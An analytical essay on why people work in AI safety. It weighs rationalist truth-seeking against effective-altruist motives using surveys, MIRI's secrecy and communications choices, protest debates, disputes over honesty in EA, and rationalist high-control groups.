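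This accusation is serious, but it is also about consequences. The commenter complains that the grants may make the world worse, which an effective altruist would want to know. People who rank truth-seeking and altruism differently will usually agree on what to do, because it is hard to do good with false beliefs. They should disagree only when an inconvenient truth seems likely to harm the cause's funding, alliances or reputation.

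Wise recalls that discovering the beginnings of effective altruism (EA) felt like "coming home" because she had found others who cared as much as she did about saving lives. LessWrong, which she read in 2011, felt new. She had studied sociology and was used to thinking about ethics and emotions. She found the site's users picky and disagreeable, but learned from them how to reason. In Boston, she went to LessWrong meetups because she enjoyed discussing ideas, and hosted EA meetups to strengthen a movement she believed was saving lives.

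After Wise had children, she kept up effective altruism and let her involvement in the rationalist community lapse, which suggests that altruism was her more basic motive. But when something she had written felt slightly wrong, she would still imagine how a rationalist critic might respond. She says that most people who identify with one movement do not identify with the other, and she thinks the organisations do best with some independence from each other. She also says that both movements, at their best, are willing to dig into weird possibilities and take ideas seriously.

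Given how many habits the communities share, effective altruism may be a truth-seeking community too. Some of its members describe it as the rationalist practice of arguing towards the truth, applied to the question of how to improve the world. This would explain why it includes people who work on shrimp welfare as well as people who buy bed nets. Shrimp welfare would embarrass a movement that existed only to raise money for bed nets. But if effective altruism exists to find out what does the most good, excluding shrimp welfare to protect its reputation would be like telling biologists not to study how snails mate because the public needs to trust biology enough to get vaccinated.

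This describes well how effective altruists argue, and it makes the order of values less clear, but their motive still differs from a curious person's. They ask what would help others most, and someone who only wanted to know the answer would have no reason to give away any money after finding it.

Rationalists have sometimes accused effective altruists of caring too little about results. *Should rationality be a movement?* (2019) reports a conversation in which two rationalists said that most effective altruists who wanted to work on AI safety lacked a "deep commitment to attempting to fix the issue", as opposed to seeming to attempt it. They did not think effective altruism was the right environment for developing that commitment. They argued that a movement that wants to grow has to care about status, and so attracts people who want it. They also thought a small team of excellent researchers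 would achieve more than a large group of enthusiasts. The author answered that effective altruism produced so many people interested in AI safety that some would turn out to be excellent.

An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, replied that the charge came with too few examples to assess. That is fair, and the rationalists' standard would be hard for anyone to meet. Wentworth's Bob, who stays with a problem because he can make progress on it, could belong to either community. Everyone in the conversation agreed that humanity's long-term future mattered overwhelmingly. The rationalists claimed only to be more serious about that aim, and did not say that truth or good puzzles should replace it.

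### Whether AI safety should leave effective altruism behind

Many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now just say they work on AI safety. Their reasons are partly practical. A campaign that needs politicians, engineers and the general public has little to gain from asking them to accept an unusual moral philosophy first. The EA name has also had a worse reputation since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent EA donor, was later convicted of fraud. Alexander had already made the intellectual case for the change by pointing out that someone can believe AI may kill everyone without holding any view about future generations.

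People who want to keep the connection to effective altruism reply that nobody yet knows how to make AI go well, so the field needs members who keep asking whether their work helps, as effective altruism teaches people to do. Some of the coming questions are also moral ones that common sense doesn't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to build the most powerful ones. And people who stop asking such questions can gain a lot of money and power from AI. A community that admires its members for doing right may make the money easier to refuse.

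They also worry that people and organisations will forget their original aim. An organisation may decide to gain influence first and use it against extinction risk later. It hires well-connected experts who care more about other issues, and the staff who care most about extinction leave. Once it has gained influence, it may no longer want to use it against extinction risk. Individuals can change too, because someone who works among government officials will start to want their approval. Nobody in the debate has measured how often this happens, though it is familiar in politics.

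Defenders of the connection have considered whether the rationalists could play this part instead. Rationalists think flexibly, many of them work on AI, and they will consider strange moral questions. The objection is that their community cares more about reasoning well than about doing good.

The moral language may not work as well as its defenders hope. One critic calls effective altruism's AI safety work a talent programme for Anthropic, and says that young members are afraid to disagree that they should take important jobs at AI companies. If the critic is right, the movement's habit of questioning has failed where the most money is at stake. Others answer that effective altruists do a large share of the unglamorous work outside the companies. Both sides base their arguments mainly on people they know.

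Some people want a separation for the opposite reason. They think AI has taken over effective altruism. *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0* (2026) complains that the movement's forum is so overwhelmingly "EA 2.0" that criticism of it is suppressed, and calls for a separate space for "EA 1.0".

The arguments for keeping moral language in AI safety seem to support altruism more than they support the EA movement. Someone who joins for the salary or the puzzles can do excellent work on a problem that someone else chose well. But somebody has to notice when the problem is no longer worth solving, and care enough to drop it. Ordinary concern for other people would be enough for that, whatever the person calls it. As the field grows and its jobs become more prestigious, it gets harder to tell from a person's work whether they have that concern.

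## What surveys and interviews show about motives

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI safety researchers why they do the work. Funders and researchers have instead asked what helped people enter the field, what their personalities are like, and which movements they belong to. The answers are only indirect evidence about motives, and some date from when the field was much smaller.

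### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom were doing, or interested in doing, work meant to improve the long-term future, a category that includes much of AI safety. It wanted to know which organisations, writings and groups had helped them, to decide what to fund. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation only, and that Open Philanthropy and its advisers mostly invited people they knew and whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good. At most 217 people answered any one question, while about ten times as many took that year's EA Survey, which was open to anyone.

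The questionnaire first asked people to think of the four things since their early teens that had most raised their "expected positive impact on the world" above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. Later they rated 34 named influences. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 10 points if it had helped someone a lot, 3 if it had helped and 1 if it had helped slightly, and subtracted the same amounts for the same degrees of hindrance. If a respondent said that CFAR had both helped and slightly hindered them, CFAR got the average, (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. In some versions of the results, Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent by its own guess at the value of their career.

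Yudkowsky's writings were among the most helpful influences on several measures, as were 80,000 Hours, local and student EA groups, and the works of Bostrom and Peter Singer. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second tier that scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others. LessWrong's score understates the site's influence because the survey asked respondents to count the Sequences under Yudkowsky.

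Some respondents found rationalist and EA ideas separately. Open Philanthropy reports that 13 of the 217 (6%) described finding two sets of ideas independently, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and learning only later that they were connected. The true share is probably higher, since nobody asked respondents about this.

Open Philanthropy classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. With some exceptions, respondents were also more likely to say that they disliked these influences, or had been hindered by them, than they were for the other influences. Several of the disliked sources still did a lot of good on balance, by the respondents' own account. Rose describes the data as mainly about success stories, and the real hostility may be greater because the sample would not have included anyone whom the rationalists had driven away completely.

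These answers show what influenced people, not what motivated them. Nate Soares, who wanted to save the world long before he read Yudkowsky, could truthfully have said on this questionnaire that Yudkowsky had helped him a lot. Someone who had never cared about the world until they read the Sequences could have given the same answer, as could a mathematician who found her favourite puzzle there.

The wording of Open Philanthropy's survey makes it hard to detect other motives. A researcher who works on alignment because it is interesting has to answer as though the purpose of their career were to do good. Open Philanthropy also chose respondents for their expected altruistic value, so most of them were probably altruistic. The answers were not anonymous, so any respondent who hoped for a grant had little reason to tell the funder that they would do the same work even if it helped nobody.

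The open questions came closer to capturing motives. They produced 867 answers about what had mattered most, and a few people named a trait of their own, such as a "generally altruistic mindset" or a naturally open mind. The wording encouraged such answers by having people compare themselves with peers who had similar abilities but not necessarily the same altruistic inclinations. Open Philanthropy sorted most of the answers only by whether they depended on EA and related ideas, so it grouped "inherent altruism" with a supportive family.

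Open Philanthropy also asked respondents for an "origin story" of a paragraph or two about how they had come to this work, and most gave one. These stories may be the best evidence about motives that anyone has collected, but Open Philanthropy published only how people first encountered the ideas and through whom. Someone with access to the stories could still count how many people mention wanting to help, being unable to refute an argument, or loving the problem.

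The survey is also old. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, before chatbots made AI risk vivid and when there were few well-paid jobs in AI safety. People who joined later may have had quite different reasons.

### Personality and values in 2024

In 2024 a for-profit company that works on alignment surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, in a similar survey, about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each person who qualified. Respondents filled in standard psychological questionnaires, including one on personality and one on moral values.

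| Measure | Group with the higher scores | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Effective altruists | U = 8,349, p ≈ 0 |
| Liberty | Alignment researchers | U = 16,035, p ≈ 0 |
| Agreeableness | Effective altruists | t = 3.07, p = 0.002 |
| Conscientiousness | Effective altruists | t = 2.78, p = 0.006 |

Here "liberty" means valuing personal freedom and resisting government control. U and t are statistics for comparing two groups, and p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike. Each of the four differences is unlikely to be due to chance in who answered, but a small p does not mean a large difference. Based on t and the approximate group sizes, the difference in agreeableness is roughly a third of a standard deviation. This means a randomly chosen effective altruist would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen member of the other group about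 60% of the time.

Both groups scored high on compassion. This is only weak evidence against the idea that alignment researchers are mostly indifferent people who like puzzles, because compassionate people don't necessarily choose their jobs out of compassion. Someone could work on agent foundations for fun and express their compassion by donating to a children's hospital.

Some of the gap in agreeableness may exist because more men do technical work. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists, and women score higher on agreeableness in most personality research. If women score half a standard deviation higher, the difference of about 23 percentage points in the share of women would produce a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.23), only around a third of the observed gap.

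The personality test is less informative about curiosity. In such tests, the closest thing to the curiosity Yudkowsky admires is an interest in ideas, which is one part of openness. The other part is a taste for art and beauty. Alignment researchers scored slightly higher on openness, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company suspected that both groups scored high mainly because of their interest in ideas, but it had not measured the two parts separately.

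The researchers' opinions about their own field are more revealing. Over 60% of them supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. One reader complained that the question combined two policies. Another calculated from the company's public data that support was about 55% among researchers who had published a paper and 75% among the rest. People drawn to discovery as Hinton once was would be unlikely to want a pause or a dramatic slowdown. But a theorist who loves alignment problems might welcome a pause because it would give them more time to work on those problems.

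Alignment researchers were also most enthusiastic about testing what AI systems can do and studying their inner workings, and much less enthusiastic about theory. If the beauty of the mathematics had drawn most of them to the field, theory should have been more popular. The company guessed that they preferred work in which progress is direct, measurable and prestigious. If so, many of them are like Wentworth's Bob, and neither rationalists nor effective altruists would recommend prestige as a motive.

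The company found that people who preferred smaller, earlier rewards to larger, later ones tended to see more promise in theory (r = 0.19, p = 0.03), and suggested that they might feel less urgency about the risk. This evidence is too weak to rely on, because each measure accounts for under 4% of the variation in the other and the company made so many comparisons that some would have produced a p of 0.03 by chance.

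### Who answered the 2024 survey

Readers questioned the quality of the sample. One, who had started the alignment survey but not finished it, thought it would mainly attract junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding, about 75% had done the work for over a year, and 18% were helping to lead an alignment organisation. The respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

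Another reader had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a research programme that was short of money. They had taken part largely so that the camp would receive the $40 donation, and were not sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations made on behalf of alignment respondents, though only seven people said they were involved with it. The company pointed out that the camp had publicly asked for funds.

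The donations also raise doubt about who answered the survey. The company gave $10,280, at $40 per person, which covers 257 of the roughly 375 respondents. The other 118 or so either did not meet its definition of an active researcher or effective altruist, or did not name a charity. The company mostly left such people in the analysis, but said its main results held up when it filtered them out.

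The main problem is that the survey compared two kinds of work, and a better sample would not solve that. Someone who left global health for alignment because they thought they could do more good there has an effective altruist's motive, but the survey counted them as an alignment researcher. Many alignment researchers belong to both movements or to neither. The differences in the table may therefore reflect differences between technical and non-technical people more than differences between rationalists and effective altruists.

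### How effective altruists rank AI risk

The company's most disputed finding was that the effective altruists it surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected other effective altruists to put AI first. On a five-point scale, they predicted an average rating of 4.43 for AI risk, but the actual average was 3.84.

A researcher on Rethink Priorities' EA Survey replied that the movement was divided. In the survey's much larger sample, global poverty ranked slightly ahead of AI risk overall, with animal welfare well behind both. But AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest both among the more than 500 respondents who worked for EA organisations and among the more than 800 who did direct work on a cause. Less involved respondents cared more about poverty.

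Part of the disagreement came from how the questions were worded. The company had asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could call all of them very promising. The EA Survey asked how much priority each cause should have for resources. This seems the better question for understanding effective altruists, because their outlook is largely about comparing causes. The company said it would give the EA Survey's rankings more weight in deciding what to do.

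In a later EA Survey, people who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to long-term causes. They were also more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. A reader had asked whether people might support AI safety simply because they expected AI to be dangerous within ten years. The resource shares don't settle this, because the survey's long-term category included global catastrophes, and someone afraid for their own life would choose it too. Agreement about the importance of the long-term future is better evidence, and it suggests that effective altruists who put AI first tend to do so partly for the sake of people not yet born, though some may have adopted that philosophy after they became worried about AI.

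### How many rationalists are effective altruists

The best figures on the rationalists come from the LessWrong census, which volunteers have run in most years since 2009. In the 2023 census, which had 558 respondents, 28% of those who answered said they were members of the effective altruism movement, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no. Julia Wise has remarked that most people in one movement do not identify with the other. These figures support her remark only if "sorta" does not count as identifying, because nearly two thirds of those who answered reported at least some attachment to effective altruism.

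Only 4% of the census respondents had found LessWrong through an effective altruism website, compared with 28% through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Their ethics are nevertheless close to those of many effective altruists. In the census, 340 people (64%) accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Only 153 respondents said plainly that they were effective altruists, so at least 187 favoured consequentialism without plainly identifying as effective altruists.

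This makes it less likely that rationalists in AI safety lack altruistic motives, since many of them seem to believe that outcomes matter a great deal. But a consequentialist can disagree with effective altruists about whose welfare counts, and choosing an ethical theory on a survey doesn't show that someone would change careers for it. The census also covers any reader of the site who chooses to respond. About 16% of the 2023 respondents worked or studied in AI, including any who were making AI more capable.

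The 2024 census had only 279 respondents, which its organiser attributed partly to promoting it less. The share leaning towards consequentialism was similar, at 62%. LessWrong's *Surveys*, the site's index of such polls, lists another census that opened in December 2025 but had no results for it as of June 2026.

### What the field's documents reveal

An academic study from 2024 looked at what people in AI safety produce and how they organise themselves. It examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. The study concludes that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community, and that this community's moral convictions are bound up with its claims to knowledge. (It calls the result an epistemic community, though whether the field fits Haas's definition is a separate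 question.)

The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career after discussions about how to do the most good. She has a moral motive before she meets anyone from the community, which then directs that motive towards AI. The study traces the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, but not of rationality. This fits the view that people enter the field to do good and pick up the rationalists' habits of thought along the way.

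Public documents are a poor guide to private reasons. Career advice written for people who want to do good addresses every reader as one of them, including those who want an interesting job. Prize competitions offer money and recognition for solving a problem, so a winner need not care what the solution is for. Studying such material can show which motives the community praises and pays for, but someone would need to talk to its members to learn which motives they have.

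### A question that would separate the motives

Interviews with people in the field have mostly covered topics other than their motives. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports expert interviews about how AI might cause a disaster. The polls listed on LessWrong include several on the tools and reading materials that alignment researchers use, and recent ones on beliefs about AI and whether to speed it up or slow it down. None of the poll titles mentions why people work on safety, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked safety researchers this directly.

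Existing data make it implausible that most people in AI safety lack altruism, and they show that rationalist writing helped many people in the field. They cannot show how many would have entered the field, or would stay in it, without altruism. People who came for the puzzles and then took a job making AI more capable are missing from every survey of safety researchers. One reader of a survey of AI safety leaders noticed a similar problem with forecasts. People who think powerful AI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so the leaders' forecasts agree more than those of experts in general.

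Simply asking researchers for their reasons would probably produce whichever answer their friends admire. It would be better to ask them to choose between jobs that satisfy different motives. Suppose that a researcher has four offers, with the same pay and equally pleasant colleagues, and has to rank them:

1. Routine testing of AI systems, which they believe would make a disaster slightly less likely.
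2. A fascinating alignment problem, which they believe will almost certainly never matter.
3. Dull work on another cause, which they believe would do more good than the testing.
4. A project to find out how dangerous AI really is, whose results nobody would be able to use.

A person who cared only about doing the most good would rank the third job highest. The second would attract someone who wanted an intellectual challenge, and the fourth someone who wanted the truth for its own sake. The first could appeal to either an altruist attached to AI safety or a person afraid for their own life. A follow-up question could distinguish these two by specifying that the danger would arrive only after the respondent's death. Most people have mixed motives, so the survey should also vary how much good each job does and record when respondents change their choice. Someone who gives up the fascinating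 problem for a tiny reduction in risk cares more about the outcome than someone who would do so only for a large reduction.

The survey would have to be anonymous, and whoever ran it should not be paying the respondents. It should include people who have left the field. It should also ask which real job offers people have turned down and what they took instead, because respondents can choose a dull job on a form without having to do it.

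## When truth-seeking conflicts with other aims

People in the rationalist community have had to make choices that a survey can only describe, because seeking or telling the truth has at times threatened their influence, alliances or safety. What they gave up helps to show whether they valued truth for its own sake, as a means to other goals, or as a constraint that allows silence but not deception.

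### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares announced that the institute would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep new results inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

One worry was information hazards, the rationalist term for truths that do harm when they spread. Instructions for making a deadly virus are a clear example. MIRI's case was less clear, because nobody could tell in advance whether an insight about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps track of a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number, so for a number between 4 and 9 it gives a square root between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and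 publishing it would not bring dangerous AI any closer. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop the programs that can. Soares thought that MIRI's work might turn out like either, and that it could take a long time to find out which. Unlike publishing a result, withholding it was a decision MIRI could reverse later.

Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. At closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would leave the room, they reported thinking more freely. Secrecy would also save them from explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, few of whom seemed to benefit. He compared MIRI's current work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into a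 few equations.

He admitted that MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from scientists elsewhere. He hoped to make up for some of the lost recruits, but did not expect to offset most of the other losses.

Someone who wanted everybody to know the truth for its own sake would have found MIRI's secrecy policy hard to accept. The first reason Soares gave for it was that MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, which fits the view of truth as a means. A constraint against deception would also have allowed the policy, since MIRI told everyone that it was keeping secrets. The researchers could still follow their own curiosity. Soares wrote that most of them shared a taste for understanding the foundations of the universe, as well as a drive to improve humanity's chances, and working in private may satisfy that taste better than working in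 public.

The policy is harder to reconcile with the idea of truth-seeking as a shared effort, because outsiders can't correct mistakes they haven't seen. When Soares reported in 2020 that MIRI's newer research had largely failed, people outside the institute could not easily judge whether the ideas had been wrong, or rescue any that were right.

### Candour about extinction

After MIRI turned from technical research to persuading governments to halt the most advanced AI development, it had to decide how openly to state its fears. It explained its choice in a 2024 communications strategy. Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, keep to views that politicians consider respectable, and avoid using up MIRI's credibility by seeming weird.

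The manager thought these people meant well but rejected their advice, mainly in the belief that a softened message would never persuade governments to do anything so drastic. The manager also thought that many other organisations were already taking the cautious approach, often with staff who privately agreed with MIRI. Another reason was that audiences were seen as tired of politics as usual and able to tell when someone was manipulating them.

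All of these are reasons to expect candour to work, so they support the view that truth is a means. In its strategy update that January, MIRI had likewise said that its communications were meant to support its policy aims, and called this kind of honesty "a good default". People who treat honesty as a constraint wouldn't call it a default, though MIRI was referring to volunteering its views rather than to never lying.

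But MIRI's staff also kept to standards that reduced the attention they received. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a new member of the communications team admitted that the team's public output over the previous six months had been disappointingly small, and attributed this to the effort to get everything right. The team also wanted to hire only writers who could restrict themselves to valid arguments, which made hiring harder. MIRI may have kept to these standards because it treats truth-seeking as a constraint on its other aims. But it may also treat truth-seeking as a means to those aims, since a campaigner needs credibility and the new employee said that MIRI didn't want to lose it. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart only by seeing how MIRI acts when a falsehood would be useful and nobody would find out, and they are unlikely to hear about such a case.

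Some people in AI safety think that anyone who fears extinction and keeps quiet about it is lying. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to a post called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, reports an objection to this. Witnesses in court swear to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth, and the objector thought "the whole truth" would be unnecessary if leaving things out were a form of lying. That may be right about the word "lie", but courts ask for the whole truth because a witness can badly mislead a jury without saying anything false. If every omission were a lie, MIRI would have been lying when it kept research private. It seems better to ask whether the listener ends up with a false belief. People who knew that MIRI was withholding results weren't misled, but a politician who hears an AI expert talk only about job losses may reasonably conclude that the expert isn't worried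 about extinction.

In June 2025, a technical researcher complained in a thread on *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that the policy professionals they met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. The researcher thought that people who hide their opinions on the way to the top will find nobody listens once they get there, but invited insiders to disagree. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that such caution helps to create the reaction people fear. Listeners pick up on social cues, so if you seem ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they will treat the belief as shameful. One reader replied that they knew nobody who spoke timidly to elected officials for this kind of reason. If Soares is right, candour and influence conflict much less than cautious people think.

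Soares and Yudkowsky took the blunt approach furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is simpler than MIRI's view in its end-of-year update for 2024, which called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. A title has little room for "extremely likely", but people who learned from the Sequences to attach probabilities to their beliefs may notice that it is missing. MIRI's communications team had also planned a detailed online reference for the nuance that a popular book would have to leave out.

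Being candid about a belief doesn't make it true. One reader of MIRI's communications strategy praised its honesty, then attacked Yudkowsky's record of predicting AI progress. Yudkowsky has said that it is easier to predict where something will end up than the steps along the way. The reader called this a cop-out because it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Another reader answered that scientists can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 but not about the weather in two months. Scientists can do this because they have physical models tested against past climates, and nobody has anything comparable for superintelligence. Still, critics could attack the forecast only because Yudkowsky had stated it plainly.

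### Scouts and soldiers

MIRI does not organise protests, which it says do not suit its strengths, though some of its staff attend them as individuals. Holly Elmore organises protests and founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, she says she feels a duty "deep in my bones" to protect sentient creatures.

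Elmore found that many rationalists and effective altruists would not join her even though they feared AI. In *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, she describes people shaking with fear because someone might photograph them next to an "unnuanced" sign. They worried that trying to persuade others would make them start to deceive themselves. They often put this in terms of Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*, in which a scout tries to see what is there and a soldier defends a position.

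Elmore answers that armies send out scouts so that soldiers can use what they find, and that a good scout will fight to be heard if an officer ignores the report. She also compares protesters to bed nets. She argues that people should consider the risks before handing nets out, but that a net that hesitated would be useless against mosquitoes. She says that she planned her campaign as a scout, protests as a soldier, and has a more accurate picture of the world as a result. She treats truth as a means, since she thinks even the most accurate picture is worth nothing if nobody acts on it, whereas the people she criticises treat it as a constraint that forbids anything that might impair their judgement.

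Elmore's critics had other reasons too. One said the metaphor proved nothing, because people can use accurate information for many things besides persuasion. Another thought the question needed more investigation, since a pause might help China get ahead, drive companies to countries with weaker rules, or let computing power build up for a sudden burst of progress afterwards. This critic added that in politics a bad fight can be worse than no fight. Someone who opposes the protests for these reasons may have examined the question as carefully as Elmore and reached a different conclusion.

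Some people avoided protests for less principled reasons. One reader admitted that protesting felt low-status, and Elmore replied that potential recruits had told her they were afraid of being "cringe". Another reader said they would hate to take part, even though they thought pause protests were among the most valuable things anyone could do. People like these may cite concern for their objectivity partly because it sounds more respectable than embarrassment.

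There is little evidence on whether campaigning corrupts judgement. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore describes having to correct a protest announcement because it contained errors her brain was "somehow blind to". A critic then wrote something that she read as an accusation of lying or manipulation, but she called the errors an unfortunate mistake that she had tried hard to fix. People who aren't campaigning also overlook errors, so one case can't settle the question. It would be more informative to count campaigners' errors before and after they took up the cause, and check whether the later ones usually favoured it.

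Campaigners may also start to attribute disagreement to people's motives. In Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025), Elmore says that AI safety insiders care more about their reputation in tech circles than about lowering the risk. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira pushes back when she psychoanalyses the people she accuses of selling out, who include Yudkowsky and Shapira himself. She may be right about some of them. But a person who attributes disagreement to motives doesn't have to answer the other side's arguments, and people who fear politics worry about picking up this habit.

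A community could instead divide the work between thinkers and campaigners. In a debate about effective altruism, one writer recommended that the movement concentrate on finding ideas, which it is good at, and leave power struggles to people who are good at those. A critic compared this to a country that loses a war and then moves its defence budget into its universities because its scholars are better than its soldiers. Dividing the work also means giving up some control of the message. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that traditional advocates may have to give up some of that control to gain the support of people whose first concerns about AI are economic.

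### Honesty and effective altruism

Elmore had defended weighing honesty against other goods years before she started campaigning about AI. In *EA Has A Lying Problem* (January 2017), the blogger Sarah Constantin accused some prominent effective altruists of being willing to sacrifice honesty for the movement's growth. One of her examples was the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give a tenth of one's income to charity for life. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had compared it to a marriage vow, which people sometimes break if the marriage becomes too harmful. He preferred this looser interpretation partly because it would let more people take part. Constantin objected that people should take a promise literally, even if a looser interpretation would attract more donors.

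Constantin also criticised Animal Charity Evaluators, which used estimates of how many people give up meat after receiving a leaflet to recommend charities. In one study, just one of 486 students who got a leaflet became vegetarian. In the organisation's own controlled study, people who received a leaflet consumed no less meat and other animal products than those who did not. A defender called this weak evidence for leafleting, but Constantin thought the organisation had made up its estimate.

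She compared unchecked claims about doing good to a stock market bubble, in which buyers look only at the current price. As an invented example, suppose each person who recommends a charity exaggerates its benefits by 10%, and the next person takes that figure at face value. After twenty recommendations, the estimate is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times the true figure. The charity then looks better than one that does five times as much good but whose benefits are reported accurately.

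Elmore asked what would follow if pressuring easily persuaded people into donating saved more lives than treating them respectfully: "How many lives is extra respect worth?" She added, in remarks a reader quoted under a 2022 repost of *EA Has A Lying Problem*, that movements usually die when their own members pick them apart, and that keeping effective altruism alive might justify some compromises.

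Many effective altruists disagreed with Constantin. One wanted to give candour almost absolute priority over immediate benefits, but thought the movement was already more honest than nearly any comparable group. He or she also said that people had challenged all of her examples at the time. Raemon, in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, roughly agreed with her main points but thought her essay lacked the cooperative spirit it called for.

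In *Response to Criticism* (2017), Constantin apologised for exaggerating for effect and for portraying Ben Todd, the head of 80,000 Hours, as wanting to ignore criticism. She also admitted that none of the statements she had quoted was itself a lie, though she stood by her interpretation of Wiblin on the pledge. She had broken her own rule in the essay that defended it, and corrected herself after readers objected. This is slight evidence that people keep to such a rule better in a group than alone.

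Her reasons for honesty support the constraint, but they are practical. She believes that dishonesty predictably damages a dishonest person's life, and that anyone tempted by a useful lie should trust the general rule over their own guess. She also thought that utilitarians had reasons to always be honest, because people gain from being known as trustworthy. Hoffman, in *Between honesty and perjury*, defended her by arguing that nobody can get anything done in the long run without reliable sources of information. The main disagreement was therefore about whether anyone can calculate when deception does more good than harm. Elmore's question depends on the campaigner knowing how many lives the donations will save, but if Constantin is right about bubbles, people who tolerate exaggeration will soon have no reliable figure.

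### Deference and high-control groups

Some rationalists have abandoned their ideals without deciding to. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community that ended up with very strange beliefs. Brennan, who is also a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups. The best known of these groups is the Zizians, whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Another was Leverage Research, which tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. Its researchers began by using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that could spread from person to person. Many came to believe in the occult, and staff had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even when deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries.

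Brennan argues, in part, that people who distrust experts and know they can't do better alone look for someone who can. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both groups, said that rationalists do let others think for them, "but not to the typical authorities". Isolation made this worse at Leverage, where researchers lived together, dated one another and received therapy from the organisation. Its research groups also kept their work secret from each other, so the more functional ones could not check the rest. MIRI's secrecy carried a similar risk, but Soares pointed out that its researchers could at least ask whether their code worked or whether they had a proof. Brennan found that groups did better when they had outside tasks like these, and worse when they spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's feelings.

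Most of the interviewees insisted that beliefs, and not just social pressure, had caused the harm. Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened, a position they had argued for seriously for years. This account is partly speculative because the group has no former members. An error in decision theory that would be harmless in a mathematician's work can hurt people when someone lives by it.

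The stakes of AI also attracted people who wanted to help but lacked the skills or the health for the available jobs, and some joined any project that promised to make them useful. One interviewee said of the Zizians' beliefs, "It's a story in which they matter". Wanting to matter is a separate motive from altruism, curiosity and fear. Soares appealed to it in 2018, when he invited applications both from people who liked "the idea of an epic calling" and from those who just cared about humanity's future. Wanting to matter can also help people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into an early rationalist group house, and he got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. He learned to program and now donates to AI safety and global health charities.

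An interviewee suggested that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Abuse and murder happen in many communities, and attract more attention when the culprits have an unusual philosophy. Testing this would require comparing rationalists with similar people, perhaps other young adults who have moved to the Bay Area without family nearby. Some critics think half a dozen dysfunctional groups is far too many for a community of this size, but they have no good comparison either. Since Brennan links all six deaths to one group, the deaths are weak evidence about rationalists in general.

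Even if the interviewee is right, a community that teaches people to think clearly should have fewer of these groups than its neighbours, not the same number. A defender could reply that the community attracts people at greater risk. Brennan thinks that the Sequences' promise of a better way to think appeals most to people with serious problems. Others may have come mainly for company. In an August 2017 essay quoted in dubsartur's *Weird Internet Communities*, Constantin wrote that the Berkeley community's core value in practice was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". The failures of people who join for friendship are weaker evidence about the effects of a commitment to truth.

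The Leverage researchers who stopped testing their beliefs against the outside world broke the rules of truth-seeking. Their conduct is evidence against the claim that people who admire the ideal will follow it, but not against the ideal itself. Brennan's remedies include keeping friends outside the group, testing beliefs against reality, and trusting long, abstract chains of reasoning less, all of which are ways of seeking truth. Deferring to others can also be a way of seeking truth. *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow* recommends relying on several people in each important field, keeping track of how their advice turns out, and accepting responsibility for your own choices.

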